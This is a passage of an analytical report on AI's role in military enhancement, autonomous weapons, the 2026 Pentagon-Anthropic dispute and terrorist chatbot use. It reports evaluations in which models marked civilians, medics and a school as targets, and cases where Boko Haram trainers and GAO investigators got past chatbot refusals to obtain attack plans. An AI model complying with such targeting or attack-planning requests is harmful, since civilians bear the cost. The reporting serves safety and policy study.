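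AI could also design the proteins and drugs that an enhancement needs. Rice's fly experiment became much faster because a researcher thought of using a different heat-sensitive protein. The biological design models that worry biosecurity researchers might find an even faster one, or a stimulant with fewer side effects. Other models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, predict how a small change in DNA affects the activity of nearby genes, which could help researchers choose what to edit.

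Fitting equipment to its wearer may bring the quickest benefit. People walk differently, and an exoskeleton that pushes at the wrong moment can tire its user. In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade and colleagues (2022) trained a model to adjust a powered boot using sensor readings. People wearing the boot walked about 9% faster and used 17% less energy over a given distance than in normal shoes. The experiment did not test the boot with armour, in mud or under gunfire.

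### What stays slow

Better-designed enhancements would still need to be tested in people. AI might reject bad drug candidates early, so that fewer trials fail, but researchers would still have to wait ten years to observe a side effect that takes ten years to appear. neurosec's *Neurotechnology in 2025* describes five patients whose brain implants still appeared safe after ten years, with about 60% of the electrodes working. A general superhuman AI might predict some long-term effects by simulation, though researchers would need results from real people before they could trust its predictions. A government could save time by skipping the trials, but it would then be testing the enhancements on the soldiers it had spent the most to train.

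Many of the traits an army would want also depend on thousands of genes. Height is one of the best understood. Yengo and colleagues (2022) linked it to about 12,000 genetic variants, which explained around 40% of the differences in height among people of European ancestry. Editing thousands of places in an adult's cells is far beyond current methods. Some single genes have large effects, especially on muscle, but changing them can cause problems elsewhere in the body.

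Developers can genetically enhance animals faster than people. Terrill (2026) reports in *Defense startup wants to make genetically enhanced military dogs* that a company launched in October with $200 million to produce such dogs for armies and police forces. Dogs are fully grown within about two years, so a breeder can soon see the results of a genetic change and try again.

### How much could embryo selection achieve?

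Parents using IVF can already have several embryos tested and choose which one to implant. In principle, a state could encourage them to choose embryos with high genetic scores for intelligence. Two estimates of the benefit differ greatly. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to 11.5 IQ points. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, put the average gain with existing technology at about 2.5 points.

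A simple formula explains most of the difference:

gain = *i* × 15 × √(*r*² ÷ 2)

Here *i* measures how far the best of a group of embryos is likely to be above the group's average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. IQ scores have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 15 points. *r*² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the genetic score predicts. The formula divides this by 2 because genetic scores vary only about half as much among siblings as among unrelated people.

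| Share of IQ differences the score predicts | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 15% | 4.8 points | 6.3 points | 10.3 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Shulman and Bostrom were estimating a maximum, and their assumptions match the bottom row. The genetic scores available in 2019 predicted roughly 5% of IQ differences, as in the top row. With ten embryos, that lower accuracy alone reduces the gain from 11.5 points to 3.6. With five embryos, the gain falls to 2.8, close to Karavani's figure. The two papers agree on the basic arithmetic and differ mainly on how much the score can predict.

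AI could help reach the results lower in the table if it had genetic data and test scores from enough people. In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect, was telling couples that choosing among ten embryos could gain them more than six IQ points. That was the company's own claim, and it would require a score close to the one in the middle row. The average gain is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues found that in large families with adult children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

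Even the full 11.5 points would take an average child only to about the 78th percentile, and armies can already find such people by testing recruits. Larger gains would require something like the repeated selection that Shulman and Bostrom also consider. Scientists would turn embryonic cells into eggs and sperm and breed several generations in a laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that five rounds might add as many as 65 points, but nobody has done this with human cells. Whatever the method, a child conceived in December 2026 would turn 18 in 2045.

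### Will machines replace enhanced soldiers first?

That delay is the main reason to think enhanced soldiers will never matter much. Armies can update a drone's software overnight and build thousands of copies. A drone needs no sleep, training from childhood or medical care after the war. If autonomous weapons keep improving until 2045, an army may have little use for a slightly cleverer or stronger infantryman.

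Al Emondi, who managed N3, argued in 2019 that machines and cyberattacks might soon make conflicts move too fast for people to manage with existing technology, and that brain interfaces could keep commanders "meaningfully involved". On this view, better machines make enhancement more necessary. But an interface mostly saves the time it takes to press a button or read a screen. A commander who needs ten seconds to judge whether a target is a school bus will still need most of that time.

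A more convincing reply is that armies will probably still need people for years to search buildings, guard prisoners and deal with civilians, and those people will get tired and carry heavy loads. The replacement argument works well against genetic programmes that take a generation, but not against a better stimulant or exoskeleton, which an army could use within a few years.

### Consent, reversibility and the law

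Soldiers obey orders, which makes it hard to know whether their consent is free. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American regulators let the Pentagon give troops pyridostigmine bromide without their informed consent. The drug was meant to protect them from nerve gas, a use the regulators had not approved. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the US National Defense University, told Military Times that any use of soldiers' brain data should require "ongoing, active informed consent", with the right to withdraw without penalty. He also wanted stronger protection for the data than American medical privacy law provides. According to Military Times, that law does not cover most makers of apps and wearable devices.

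Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, argues that soldiers could agree to use an interface that automatically adjusts the brain, but be unable to understand how it influences them from moment to moment. Some patients with deep-brain stimulation have said they felt like a machine. If a device misread a soldier's brain and contributed to an unlawful killing, a court might struggle to divide the blame among the soldier, the commander and the manufacturer.

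How long a change lasts therefore matters a lot. A stimulant wears off in hours, and a soldier can take off a headset after a mission, as Emondi wanted, but removing an implant takes surgery. Keeping an implant may also be difficult. After Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, hundreds of blind users had devices that nobody would repair. A genetic change may be permanent, and an embryo cannot consent to being edited. Davis and colleagues want the United States and its allies to ban both enhancement without consent and genetic edits that children would inherit, and to back the ban with sanctions and export controls. In 2020 a French defence ethics committee approved research into "augmented soldiers" but opposed changes that would undermine a soldier's free will or return to civilian life.

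International law was not written with altered soldiers in mind. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether any new weapon, "means or method of warfare" would be illegal to use. China has joined the protocol, and the United States has not, though the Pentagon conducts its own legal reviews of weapons. A brain interface used to fire a missile is probably part of a weapon and so needs a review, but a pill that keeps the operator awake probably is not, even if it affects the decision to fire. Lawyers disagree about the cases in between. Governments keep most reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how a state has classified an enhancement.

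### Who could run such a programme?

Access to AI is unlikely to be the main constraint, because questions about sleep, prosthetic limbs or inherited disease look like ordinary medicine and an AI company has little reason to refuse them. Money, patients and time are much scarcer. A large state can pay for trials, order soldiers to attend check-ups and treat anyone who is injured. Companies can do parts of the work, as Neurable and the dog start-up show, and they may sell to civilians first.

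Armed groups can use the simplest methods. Fighters in Syria's civil war took Captagon, an illegal amphetamine. A well-funded group might also buy commercial exoskeletons. Breeding soldiers would require fertility clinics, willing families and nearly two uninterrupted decades. Aum Shinrikyo lasted only 11 years before police raids broke it up.

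## Autonomous weapons: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Drones may one day make enhanced soldiers unnecessary, but most drones still need a person to fly them or choose their targets. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether the company could forbid the military to use its Claude models in weapons that work without such a person, or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic lost its place in American defence systems as a result, and the dispute led to two court rulings that reached different conclusions.

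### What makes a weapon autonomous

Some autonomous weapons, which need no further human input once activated, are decades old. Warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. This is a fairly easy choice for a machine because almost anything flying fast towards the ship is a threat. The choice is harder in a town, where a machine would have to tell a soldier from a farmer, and a fighting soldier from one who is surrendering. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons.

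Many military AI systems only suggest targets, and a person approves them. Peter Asaro, quoted in Scientific American, accepts that a human decision on the final list is the kind of supervision campaigners want, but says how thoroughly anyone checks the list is a separate question. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies' "red lines" set a very low bar because they forbid weapons with no human involvement, while the companies help build tools that find and rank targets for people to approve.

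Armies may already have used weapons that choose and kill targets without human approval. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that drones had full authority to do this in one test. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim and officially says it does not field such weapons. A single claim from someone in the industry is weak evidence that the test happened.

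### Could a swarm destroy a city?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because they don't each need a human operator, so an attacker could launch as many as they can buy. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, he suggested that a shipping container could hold a million small lethal drones.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy, replied in 2017 to an earlier version of this argument. He thought it assumed that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill civilians, that no defence would work, and that terrorists would get military weapons and be able to organise an enormous attack. Small drones also have short ranges, so someone has to bring them close to the target.

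Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities are the best evidence of what drones do in large numbers. On 7 September 2025, Russia launched about 810 drones and decoys in one night, a record at the time. Ukraine said it shot down or jammed 747 of them (92%). At least four people died. Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones in 2025. United Nations monitors attributed 682 civilian deaths that year to long-range weapons, including missiles, which is fewer than one death for every 70 drones.

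These drones differ from the ones Russell fears. Most fly to coordinates a person chose beforehand, often a power station's, and do not look for people. Smaller piloted drones are closer to his description. They have chased individual civilians in front-line cities such as Kherson, and the UN counted almost 600 deaths from short-range drones in 2025. Each of those drones needed a pilot, and jamming the pilot's radio link could often stop it. An autonomous drone would need neither the pilot nor the link, so the number of pilots would no longer limit the number of drones, and jamming would be a weaker defence.

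Attackers can get around a drone's limited range by transporting it close to the target. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from lorries in which it had hidden them, near air bases deep inside Russia. But that operation took about 18 months to prepare, and Ukraine said it used roughly as many operators as drones. At that ratio, a million drones would need about a million operators. Autonomy could replace the operators, but people would still have to build, store, transport and launch the drones without anyone noticing.

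As a rough calculation, suppose that an attacker wants to kill a quarter of a city of one million people, which is about the lower estimate of the share killed in Hiroshima, and that half of the drones that get through kill one person each. That success rate and the $500 price are both assumptions.

| Share of drones that get through | Drones needed | Cost at $500 each |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, as in the September 2025 attack | 6.25 million | $3.1 billion |
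| 50% | 1 million | $500 million |
| 100% | 500,000 | $250 million |

Ukraine said it made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, so a large state could reach the lower figures. No terrorist group has come near that scale. The interception rate might fall if a million drones arrived together, or if the city had no defences because nobody expected an attack. The table doesn't account for people taking shelter after the first wave, which would raise the figures.

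Better coordination would help the attacker too. In a true swarm, drones share information with one another. Focus Technica's *The Pentagon is already testing tomorrow's AI-powered swarm drones, ships* describes a staged US Navy exercise at sea in which a handful of air and sea drones exchanged information and helped an allied force hit six out of six fast patrol boats.

Drones seem more likely to make a city unliveable than to kill a large share of its people directly. In January 2026 Russian drones and missiles left about half of Kyiv's apartment buildings without heating in freezing weather, and the mayor urged residents to leave temporarily if they could. Most stayed, and engineers restored much of the heating. A state that did damage faster than engineers could repair it might harm a whole city, but it could do so with drones that need very little AI.

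### The contract and the refusal

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic became the first of them to work on classified networks, and its models became part of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir.

Relations soured after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. In *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid*, an official alleges that Anthropic asked whether the military had used its software in the raid, which suggested that the company might not approve. Anthropic denied asking.

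The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Wonkette's *Anthropic CEO Scratches Pete Hegseth's Belly While Telling Him No* reproduces the February statement in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refused to drop them. He called frontier models "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. As far as he knew, he added, the two exceptions had not delayed the military's use of Claude. His objection to autonomous weapons was therefore mainly to the limits of current technology, which better models could in principle overcome.

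On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he was designating the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might let an enemy tamper with military systems. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

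### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one of the designations on 26 March. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the government's lawyers put less weight on Anthropic's supposed betrayal than on the danger of sabotage. They said the company could insert a hidden "kill switch" because it controls how Claude is trained. In June the president issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, but the lawsuits continued.

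On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she found that the Pentagon had punished the company for its public criticism of the government, which the First Amendment protects. She also found that officials had misunderstood how the technology works and had given Anthropic no chance to correct them. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The department had already planned to finish removing it by 30 September.

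The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law concerned what a supplier does, not why. It also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in the other case. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

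Both rulings can stand because Lin asked why the government acted, while the appeals court asked whether Claude's restrictions could count as a risk under a different law. Under the appeals court's ruling, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it, but the rest of the federal government can still buy from Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It says in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November.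 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to accept it, on the limited evidence that the full court has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters elect the president and Congress, not Anthropic's managers, so a private vendor should not be able to forbid a weapon the law allows. A limit trained into a model also raises a practical problem. Unlike a limit written into a contract, which the two parties can dispute, it can stop the model from working during an operation, when a commander has no time to appeal.

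Anthropic can reply that refusing to sell something is different from governing the army. Amodei's reliability argument is also the kind of warning customers normally want from a manufacturer. If the Pentagon disagreed, it could have bought another model. The 17 former national security officials who supported Anthropic in October thought the designation was a sham, with reasons supplied only after the decision was made. According to MeriTalk, they warned that AI developers will stop building safeguards if they can be blacklisted for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes.

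The Pentagon is right that it cannot base its plans on a supplier that might refuse at a critical moment. That justifies ending the contract, but it is a much weaker reason for forcing defence contractors to drop Claude from their military work, particularly since Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly.

"Any lawful use" is also a loose limit on autonomous weapons, because American law does not prohibit them and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them, Directive 3000.09. A supplier that accepts the phrase is relying on the Pentagon to limit its own use of these weapons.

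### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract language it published allows all lawful purposes but bars the military from using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This looks like Anthropic's limit, but it would apply to fewer weapons if the Pentagon loosened its policy. OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, which would keep them from running on board drones.

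Google followed in April with a deal for classified work, Sabin (2026) reports in *Future of Cybersecurity*. More than 560 of its employees had signed a letter asking the company to refuse. Google says it prohibits the use of its AI for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", which is open to interpretation. xAI also has a classified deal. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

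One company's refusal can delay a large state but probably can't stop it, because so many other suppliers are willing. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, told Sabin that his command is building systems that can switch between models, even Chinese open ones. He also said the command would never release a tool with no human in control, so at least part of the military currently sets itself a limit similar to Anthropic's.

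### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement, the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. A strike that day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a military compound. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children. That count relies on Iranian figures that nobody has independently verified, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian report *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. News reports attribute the strike to the United States. The Pentagon has declined to comment while its investigation continues.

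AI's part in the strike is less clear. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* summarises a September investigation by Bloomberg, which blamed "flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI". According to Bloomberg, some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven too much when selecting targets. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. Satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 show that a wall had separated the school from the compound for years, so up-to-date images could have shown a careful analyst that the two sites were separate.

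The link to Claude is weaker still. Karen Hao, a journalist interviewed by Science Friday, cites press reports that the military used Claude to analyse intelligence and identify around 1,000 targets in Iran. Nobody has shown publicly that the school was one of them. Maven also contains other AI, so evidence that it helped select the school would not prove that Claude did. Van Roo explains in *Measuring the Machines that Kill* that Maven's older image-recognition models could already do four of the six targeting steps in 2024, before Claude was added.

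Speed may have mattered as much as the model. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. If 50 teams had checked them all that day, each would have had about 72 minutes per target. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets weeks earlier, which allowed more time for each check but also for the information to go out of date. As far as anyone knows, a person approved the targets under the rules Anthropic had asked for, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike.

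### Asking models to mark targets

In October Anthropic published new rules for all its customers, which took effect on 12 November. BusinessToday's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* says they explicitly cover arming drones and writing guidance and control software for weapons. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had seen new patterns of misuse, including in weapons development. Its September threat report had described people using Claude to build drone vision systems.

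Five days later, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reported how models behave when someone ignores such rules. Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI, tested 14 models from eight developers in three settings.

In the first, the researchers simulated a fictional Ukrainian battlefield with soldiers, civilians, medics and ambulances, and asked models to mark military targets in images from almost 200 viewpoints. In the second, a model reported whether it detected people during a long drone survey. Each time it reported people, a simulated strike followed and the model was shown the result. In the third, the researchers asked models to find military targets in real satellite images of Minab that included the school.

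Most models did as asked. In the drone images, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses to plain requests, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79%. Another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5.5, did so in only 36%, but this rose to 82% when the researchers tried to overcome its refusals. These percentages measure how often models marked any target, not how often they marked the wrong one, so a response that marked only a tank would count. But models also marked ambulances, medics and surrendering soldiers, and Opus 5.5 marked 14 civilians in one scene.

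In the survey, most models continued after seeing casualties. In one run, GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and was shown images of a strike's aftermath after 20 of its reports. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes a run in which Opus 5.5 helped identify six people, including two small children, before refusing to continue.

Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%, and OpenAI's three models never marked it when asked plainly. With only 32 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 82% for Opus and as high as about 11% for each OpenAI model. These ranges don't overlap, so the gap between the companies is real for this task, though it comes from one school and one set of images. When the researchers tried to overcome refusals, OpenAI's models marked the school 9, 11 and 13 times, which narrowed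 the gap.

Anthropic's models have become more willing to mark targets in satellite images over the past year. NDTV reports in a second article that Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, against 92% for Opus 5.5. Vals connects the change to Anthropic's new "constitution" of January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave and, according to Vals, puts less emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but a new model differs from an old one in many other ways, including how well it reads satellite images.

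Vals did not measure how accurate the models would be in a real weapon, whether their choices would comply with the laws of war, or how they would perform within the American military's procedures, where lawyers and commanders check targets. It had no access to the versions that companies supply to governments. UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets* adds that general-purpose models are too slow, and drones' onboard computers too limited, for the models to be used easily in real time. Vals also did not compare the models with ordinary image-recognition software, which armed forces have used for years. The test therefore provides little evidence about uplift, though it shows that these companies' safeguards are much weaker for conventional weapons than for biological ones.

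Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said the examples broke its rules. A spokesperson said the company was already developing more safeguards and that it bans users it catches. OpenAI also said its rules prohibit such uses and that it is working on safeguards against misuse involving drones. Google said its models are not intended for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond.

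In September, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* (2026) announced new classifiers to block misuse for surveillance and conventional weapons, yet no classifier blocked any of the Vals requests. Perhaps those classifiers detect attempts to build weapons but not requests to draw boxes around objects in a picture. A classifier that blocked every such request would also hinder rescue teams that use drones to search for survivors.

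As a result, in November 2026 the Pentagon could not use Claude for most of its work, even though a member of the public with an ordinary account could ask it to mark targets and usually get an answer. Better safeguards would restrict this use of Claude, but Anthropic found in September tests that Chinese open-weight models, though behind the best closed ones, also had a worrying ability to identify targets.

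## Ordinary accounts: Boko Haram and the GAO test

An armed group can open a commercial chatbot account almost as easily as anyone else. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge University, published a study of how Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, had used such accounts. Four months later the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had posed as ordinary users and got attack plans from four popular chatbots.

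Boko Haram has far more people and experience than a small cell. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million. The movement's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State network, and JAS.

### Trainers, subscriptions and AI units

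Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade, which helped her persuade 27 former members to talk. She conducted a total of 57 interviews with them in 2025 and 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* lists the systems they named: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

ISWAP's training started in about 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State visited the faction's camps and taught selected commanders how to phrase requests and get past refusals. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops with encryption software, arranged paid subscriptions to several services, and helped again when a chatbot would not answer. Other jihadist contacts trained JAS.

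Both factions then set up units to run the accounts. ASIS International says the units had five to 20 people, while NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI* mentions a JAS unit of 23 people who worked in a solar-powered room. The units included engineers and bomb-makers. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots, so they passed questions up to the unit or a commander. Boko Haram's specialists could ask a chatbot for help and knew enough about weapons to judge some of its answers, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's leaders had nobody outside the sect to ask when an experiment failed.

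In Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, a former ISWAP commander said fighters used AI mainly to learn about guns and bombs, improve surveillance and plan attacks. Others said they had asked it about captured weapons, drones, secure communications and why an attack had failed. One former fighter recalled sending 200 men on an attack and losing 60. He said the group later learned, with AI's help, that 20 men were sometimes enough. Some questions would have been too innocuous for any safeguard to catch, such as how to jump a ditch on a motorcycle. Fighters needed to know this because the army had dug trenches around its bases.

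### What the interviews leave open

Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 people, all of whom had left the group and were describing events from memory. Premium Times reviewed the 93-page report and found no platform records or forensic evidence connecting Boko Haram to the systems named. The report does not indicate whether Juelich asked the companies to confirm any of these accounts. She acknowledges that she could not corroborate several claims because the group is secretive and active members are hard to reach. A fighter who received advice from an AI unit had only the unit's word that it came from a chatbot. Former members may also have reasons to play down what they did.

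People from two rival factions described similar training and similar units, so they are unlikely to have invented the whole story. The general claim that Boko Haram organised its use of chatbots is therefore better supported than any single anecdote about a battle.

The evidence that any of this made the group more dangerous is much weaker. Juelich did not measure whether its attacks became more effective, and according to HSToday she does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. She recorded that former members believed it helped. ASIS International treats their accounts as a sign of uplift, but the jihadist networks that brought AI training to Nigeria have long spread weapons skills and drone knowledge by the same routes. If the group's bombs became more powerful after a visit, the visitors may have contributed more than the chatbots. Infantry manuals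 also explain why a small unit can sometimes do better than a large one.

Company records could settle part of this by showing what the units asked and what answers they got. A researcher could also compare the attacks of commanders who had AI training with those of commanders who had only human trainers, though the records needed for that would be very hard to get from an insurgency. ASIS International says most of the use the study describes took place in 2024, so the study doesn't show how well the safeguards of late 2026 work.

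### Improving familiar attacks

Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, thinks the interviews fit his own work. He says in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that AI is less likely to produce brand-new weapons than to be a "force multiplier" that improves what groups can already do. Klein had earlier helped lead a two-day workshop where 26 experts from eleven countries imagined how terrorists might exploit AI (Leiden University, 2024). CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

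Klein's explanation is that AI lets a group do some of its trial and error without carrying out attacks. Insurgents normally learn from failed attacks, in which they lose fighters. A chatbot lets them consider several changes before they risk anyone, and unlike a manual, it can respond to a description of their equipment and the problem they met. That only helps if the advice is good. One former member told Juelich, "We believe it knows everything," and a group that trusts a chatbot that much may be slow to notice its mistakes.

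Even a small increase in deadliness could kill many people. Averaged over about 17 years, 43,000 deaths is roughly 2,500 a year. If AI made the violence a tenth deadlier, about 250 more people would die every year, which is more than die in nearly any single terrorist attack.

### Four chatbots and two scenarios

The GAO ran its test in the spring of 2026 without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had asked for the investigation. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the report (GAO-27-108814) is dated 16 October, and the GAO released it on 18 November. It covers the four most-used platforms in the versions consumers could then buy: Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 series behind ChatGPT.

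The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to each of two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. Every chatbot refused at first, but the investigators got around the refusals and had usable information from each one in less than 12 hours. The published report leaves out their prompts and does not identify which chatbot produced which plan.

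A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosive device would work, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, and other experts thought the grid attacks would have an effect. The GAO called the plans "largely viable", but they contained errors. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked barriers, and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event. The investigators changed some checks for safety and did not test every instruction.

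The investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). OpenAI complained that the GAO report did not make clear which details came from which source.

### How much did the chatbots add?

The GAO, quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), concedes that the details "were not novel" and that many are online. It says the advantage was speed, because planning that could have taken weeks or months took hours. It adds that the platforms could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

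Anthropic objected that the GAO had not tested how far someone could get without a model, so it had no measure of uplift. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring the gain in speed was outside its scope, so "weeks or months" is an estimate.

Hassan said the threat "is no longer theoretical" and that without action by Congress a major AI-assisted attack was a question of "when – not if". She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January and plans an early hearing. She is right that all four safeguards failed, but her prediction goes further than the test can support. The test did not require anyone to buy materials, build anything or hide from the police. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work for the GAO, told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the store for you. The trained investigators may also have asked better questions than most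 attackers would.

Attackers have nevertheless used chatbots before. ASIS International cites investigators' logs showing that the driver of a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He shot himself, and the explosion injured seven other people, none fatally.

All four companies told the GAO that their products had improved since the test. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined person could get harmful material by lying about a request's purpose, but said it could not verify the findings. It asked for more detail to reproduce them, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of ChatGPT's responses, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. The GAO has not checked that result.

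### Behind the first refusal

OpenAI's review also helps explain why safeguards fail against a patient user. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the company judged that three of 325 responses fell short of its policies, a failure rate of 0.9%. But if each request had an independent 0.9% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who made 325 requests would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one. If OpenAI cut the failure rate by 90%, that chance would drop to about 26%, but a user who asked four times as many questions would raise it to about 70%. The company's count may also be too low, because several harmless answers can add up to a harmful plan.

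Models have failed much more often in other tests. ASIS International reports that models refused only 57% of prompts that Tech Against Terrorism took from real terrorism cases.

*A Weak First Lock* argues that how much the GAO's result matters depends on the defences behind refusal, most of which are unfinished. The next defence is monitoring by the company, and a user who keeps trying is easier to notice. Walsh said that a company he did not name had reviewed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts with his team. By the company's count, the model had refused about a third and steered about another third towards something safer. That gave the company around 200 warnings about one user in a short time.

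Yet only one of the four companies suspended an investigator's account after suspicious exchanges, and it did so after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversations, but the GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safety measures or faults. A review that takes a few days is too slow to stop someone from getting a plan in 12 hours. It could still stop the attack, because gathering materials takes time, but only if the company tells the police. Hassan wants companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement.

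Other defences don't depend on AI companies. A shopkeeper can report a strange purchase, a friend can report a threat, and guards and barriers can protect a likely target. These matter most when an attacker uses a chatbot whose maker does little monitoring.

### From a bomb to a city

The attacks in the GAO's scenarios would do far less damage than a weapon that destroys a city. A truck bomb in Mogadishu in October 2017, one of the deadliest ever, killed 587 people. It would take more than 400 attacks that deadly to kill a quarter of the people in a city of one million. Boko Haram's entire war has killed fewer people than the Hiroshima bomb. When attackers damaged two substations in North Carolina in December 2022, about 45,000 customers lost electricity, and engineers restored it within days.

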